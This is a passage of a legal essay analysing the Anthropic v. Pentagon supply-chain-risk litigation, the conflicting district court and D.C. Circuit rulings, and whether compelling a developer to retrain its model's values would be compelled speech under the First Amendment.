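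She added that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* too, because the fear of sabotage could not justify a ban covering agencies with no role in national security, or a ban on private business between Anthropic and defence contractors. She also relied on the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. This last point is weaker than the others, because a product can be valuable even if its maker is untrustworthy, and negotiators often make inconsistent threats. Still, an official who really suspected sabotage would be unlikely to want to force the suspect to keep supplying him. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

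Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security. But when she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no. A judge who deferred to a bare statement that officials had lost "trust" in a company could not tell an attempt to stop criticism from a real security problem.

### What Anthropic won and lost

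Anthropic also won on grounds unrelated to speech. The government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by blacklisting the company without telling it the accusations or letting it reply. Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert sabotage, so a company that openly insists on a contract term is not a supply chain risk. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

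Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. The claim resembled the steel companies' argument in *Youngstown*, but Anthropic had supported it with little more than passing references to procurement laws. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claims against four bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, because there was no evidence that they had taken part. A narrower statutory claim failed against NASA and four other agencies, which had taken only interim steps. Lin did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint.

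Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the actions were unlawful, the cancellation of Hegseth's measures, and a permanent injunction. She left the exact terms to a separate order. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose a supplier that accepted its clause.

### The opposite answer in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As Lawfare explains, a company challenges such an exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court said Anthropic had not shown that its speech "has been chilled" during the litigation.

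On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the court's reasoning on free speech. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation. But he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a large contract anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the company rejected the clause. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults mattered little because his post was plainly about that rejection. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so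 she did not reach the First Amendment question.

The majority also took seriously the military's worry that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas calling this a "deeply sobering prospect."

The timeline supports Katsas's view more than Lin allowed. Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the clause. He carried it out when the company did not accept the clause, so it is hard to argue that the February 26 statement caused the designation, although earlier criticism may have led Hegseth to choose such a harsh threat. Michael's memo is still strong evidence for Lin's view, because he listed the company's conduct in the press among his reasons.

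The two courts were also judging different punishments. Katsas considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute can explain. The wider bans forced the federal housing regulator to drop Claude and barred a company that sold food to the Army from using Claude for its accounts, which such a dispute cannot explain. A judge could accept Katsas's explanation of the exclusion and still find the wider bans retaliatory. The courts directly disagree about Hegseth's narrower designation under the 2010 law, which Lin found retaliatory as well.

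Neither ruling binds the other court. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

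Katsas's finding leaves open whether the First Amendment protects the refusal itself. If it does, Anthropic might have a claim even if the Pentagon punished it for refusing and not for speaking.

### The order Hegseth threatened

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The Act clearly covers a factory that already makes what the Army needs, but it is less clear that officials can use it to make a company create a different product or sell on terms it has never offered. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it had never sold the Pentagon a version of Claude without the two restrictions.

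Congress could remove that objection by amending the Act, and Anthropic would then need a constitutional argument. Its best argument would be the rule against compelled speech. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite a pledge. The government generally cannot make people express a belief they do not hold, even in wartime.

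Anthropic did not base its case on this rule. Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, made the argument in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, which starts from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith wanted to design wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and feared Colorado would prosecute her under its anti-discrimination law. The Supreme Court held that the state could not force her to create expressive work with a message she rejected.

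Özden compares Smith's websites to Claude. Anthropic calls its document on the model's values Claude's constitution, and uses it to produce training conversations and to rank possible answers. His argument runs as follows:

1. Writing the constitution is speech in the ordinary sense, since a philosopher and her colleagues are setting out moral views.
2. Training the model on it is also expressive, because researchers have to judge whether the model refuses too often, whether it has become preachy and when to stop.
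3. The trained model is the finished work. Its weights carry the constitution's values, much as the code behind a website carries its designer's words.
4. Making Anthropic rewrite the constitution and retrain the model is therefore like making Smith design a website for a wedding she objects to.

The argument does not depend on whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech. In a brief supporting the company, EFF and other groups had relied on the answers, citing *Barnette*. Özden points out that the government could get around their approach by making Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, then running the model itself. The answers would then no longer be Anthropic's.

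### A parade and a recruiting office

*Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) helps Özden with the difficulty that a general-purpose model has no single message. Private organisers ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade and let almost anyone march. Massachusetts courts ordered them to include a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march behind its own banner. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a parade is expression and that the organisers could decide what to leave out, even though they admitted many different voices and had no one clear theme. A developer could make the same argument about a constitution that covers everything from medical advice to jokes.

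The government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Many law schools restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded by denying federal money to universities that did not give the military the same access as other employers. The law schools argued that having to send e-mails and put up notices for the recruiters forced them to help spread a message they opposed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim without dissent. It held that the law regulated the schools' conduct and that the small amount of speech required was incidental. It also reasoned that students would not think a school agreed with every recruiter it let in, and that the schools remained free to criticise the military. The Court added that Congress could have required access directly, under its power to raise armies.

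These decisions are consistent because the parade organisers were speaking through their choice of marchers, while a law school says very little by lending someone an interview room. A judge would therefore need to determine whether the government's order changes the developer's own speech or only makes the developer provide a service.

The third step of Özden's argument is the weakest. The code behind Smith's website puts her own words on the screen, but nobody can recover Claude's constitution by inspecting the weights. Colorado had also agreed that Smith's websites were expressive, and the Pentagon would not concede that about a model. But the argument can work without this step. If the order makes employees write things they reject, that writing is compelled speech, whether or not the weights are speech.

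His factual claims are weaker. He assumes that only a rewritten constitution could have satisfied the Pentagon, partly because Michael had publicly complained about the existing one, and he infers that Claude Gov would have refused some of the Pentagon's requests. But the Pentagon demanded a different contract in February, and Lin found that the policy containing the two restrictions was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

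### A contract term, a filter and a set of values

An order under the Defense Production Act to drop the two restrictions from the contract would probably not be compelled speech. The restrictions governed what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and dropping them would not require Anthropic to write any new training material. Anthropic could still say publicly that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons. This is very close to *FAIR*, in which the schools had to admit military recruiters but remained free to protest. The answer would change if the contract required Anthropic to certify that Claude was safe for such weapons, because the company would then be stating something it believed to be false.

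An order to turn off a filter is harder to classify. On the commercial version of Claude, separate software scans for activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes blocks it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An order to disable a filter would therefore have achieved little in the Pentagon's case. If another developer's military model had such a filter, *FAIR* would again favour the government, because the developer would be supplying a tool for use inside a closed network. An order covering a public chatbot would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the developer is deciding what to present to its readers, and *Moody* protects at least some decisions of that kind. The developer's claim would be strong if the filter enforced the developer's standards on hateful language, and much weaker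 if it only detected stolen passwords.

An order to retrain a model's values most resembles *303 Creative*. Suppose the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to produce a Claude that selects human targets without approval. Some of the work would be technical and express no belief, such as teaching the model to read radar images. But the staff might also have to rewrite the passages on when killing is justified, and compose thousands of sample conversations in which Claude defends an attack they think is wrong. The government would say that this writing is incidental to supplying military equipment. But the incidental speech in *FAIR* was telling students when and where to find a recruiter, and writing a moral argument one rejects is much more like designing Smith's website in *303 Creative*.

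The government could get around this claim by taking a copy of the weights and having its own engineers retrain the model. Anthropic would then have a complaint about its property, but the government would not have forced it to express anything. Özden faults EFF's theory for leaving the government a way to get the model it wants, but his own theory also leaves it one. The rule against compelled speech protects the people who would have to write the training material, but it does not give a developer the right to stop others who hold the model from changing its character.

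If an order did compel speech, Özden assumes that strict scrutiny would apply, though he admits that Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in *303 Creative* treats the ban on coerced speech as closer to an absolute rule. National defence is a compelling interest, but the government would also have to show that it needed this company's help, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". The government would have a far stronger case if no other model could do an urgent defensive task.

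The purpose of the order matters as well. Özden imagines a "Patriotic AI Act" that requires every model to support the administration's policies and express confidence in the President. A court should strike that down whichever theory it adopts. He also imagines a law against training civilian robots to kill, which might face strict scrutiny because it regulates the values a company teaches. He would instead forbid the robot to kill and let the manufacturer decide how to comply, for example with a physical lock. This is good advice for robots but less useful for chatbots, which mostly produce text.

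Laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports make developers publish statements, which can also be compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Özden is therefore too optimistic when he says that laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports would face only the most lenient review.

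If the government cannot order a developer to express certain values, it also cannot use its contracts to punish the developer for refusing. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could choose which programmes to pay for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside them. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon may decline to buy a model that will not select targets, but may not cut the developer off from every other agency and contractor until it rewrites the values in all its models. A developer punished for refusing to rewrite them could accept Katsas's finding that the refusal caused the punishment and still win. The argument would help Anthropic less, because what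 it refused in February was a contract term.
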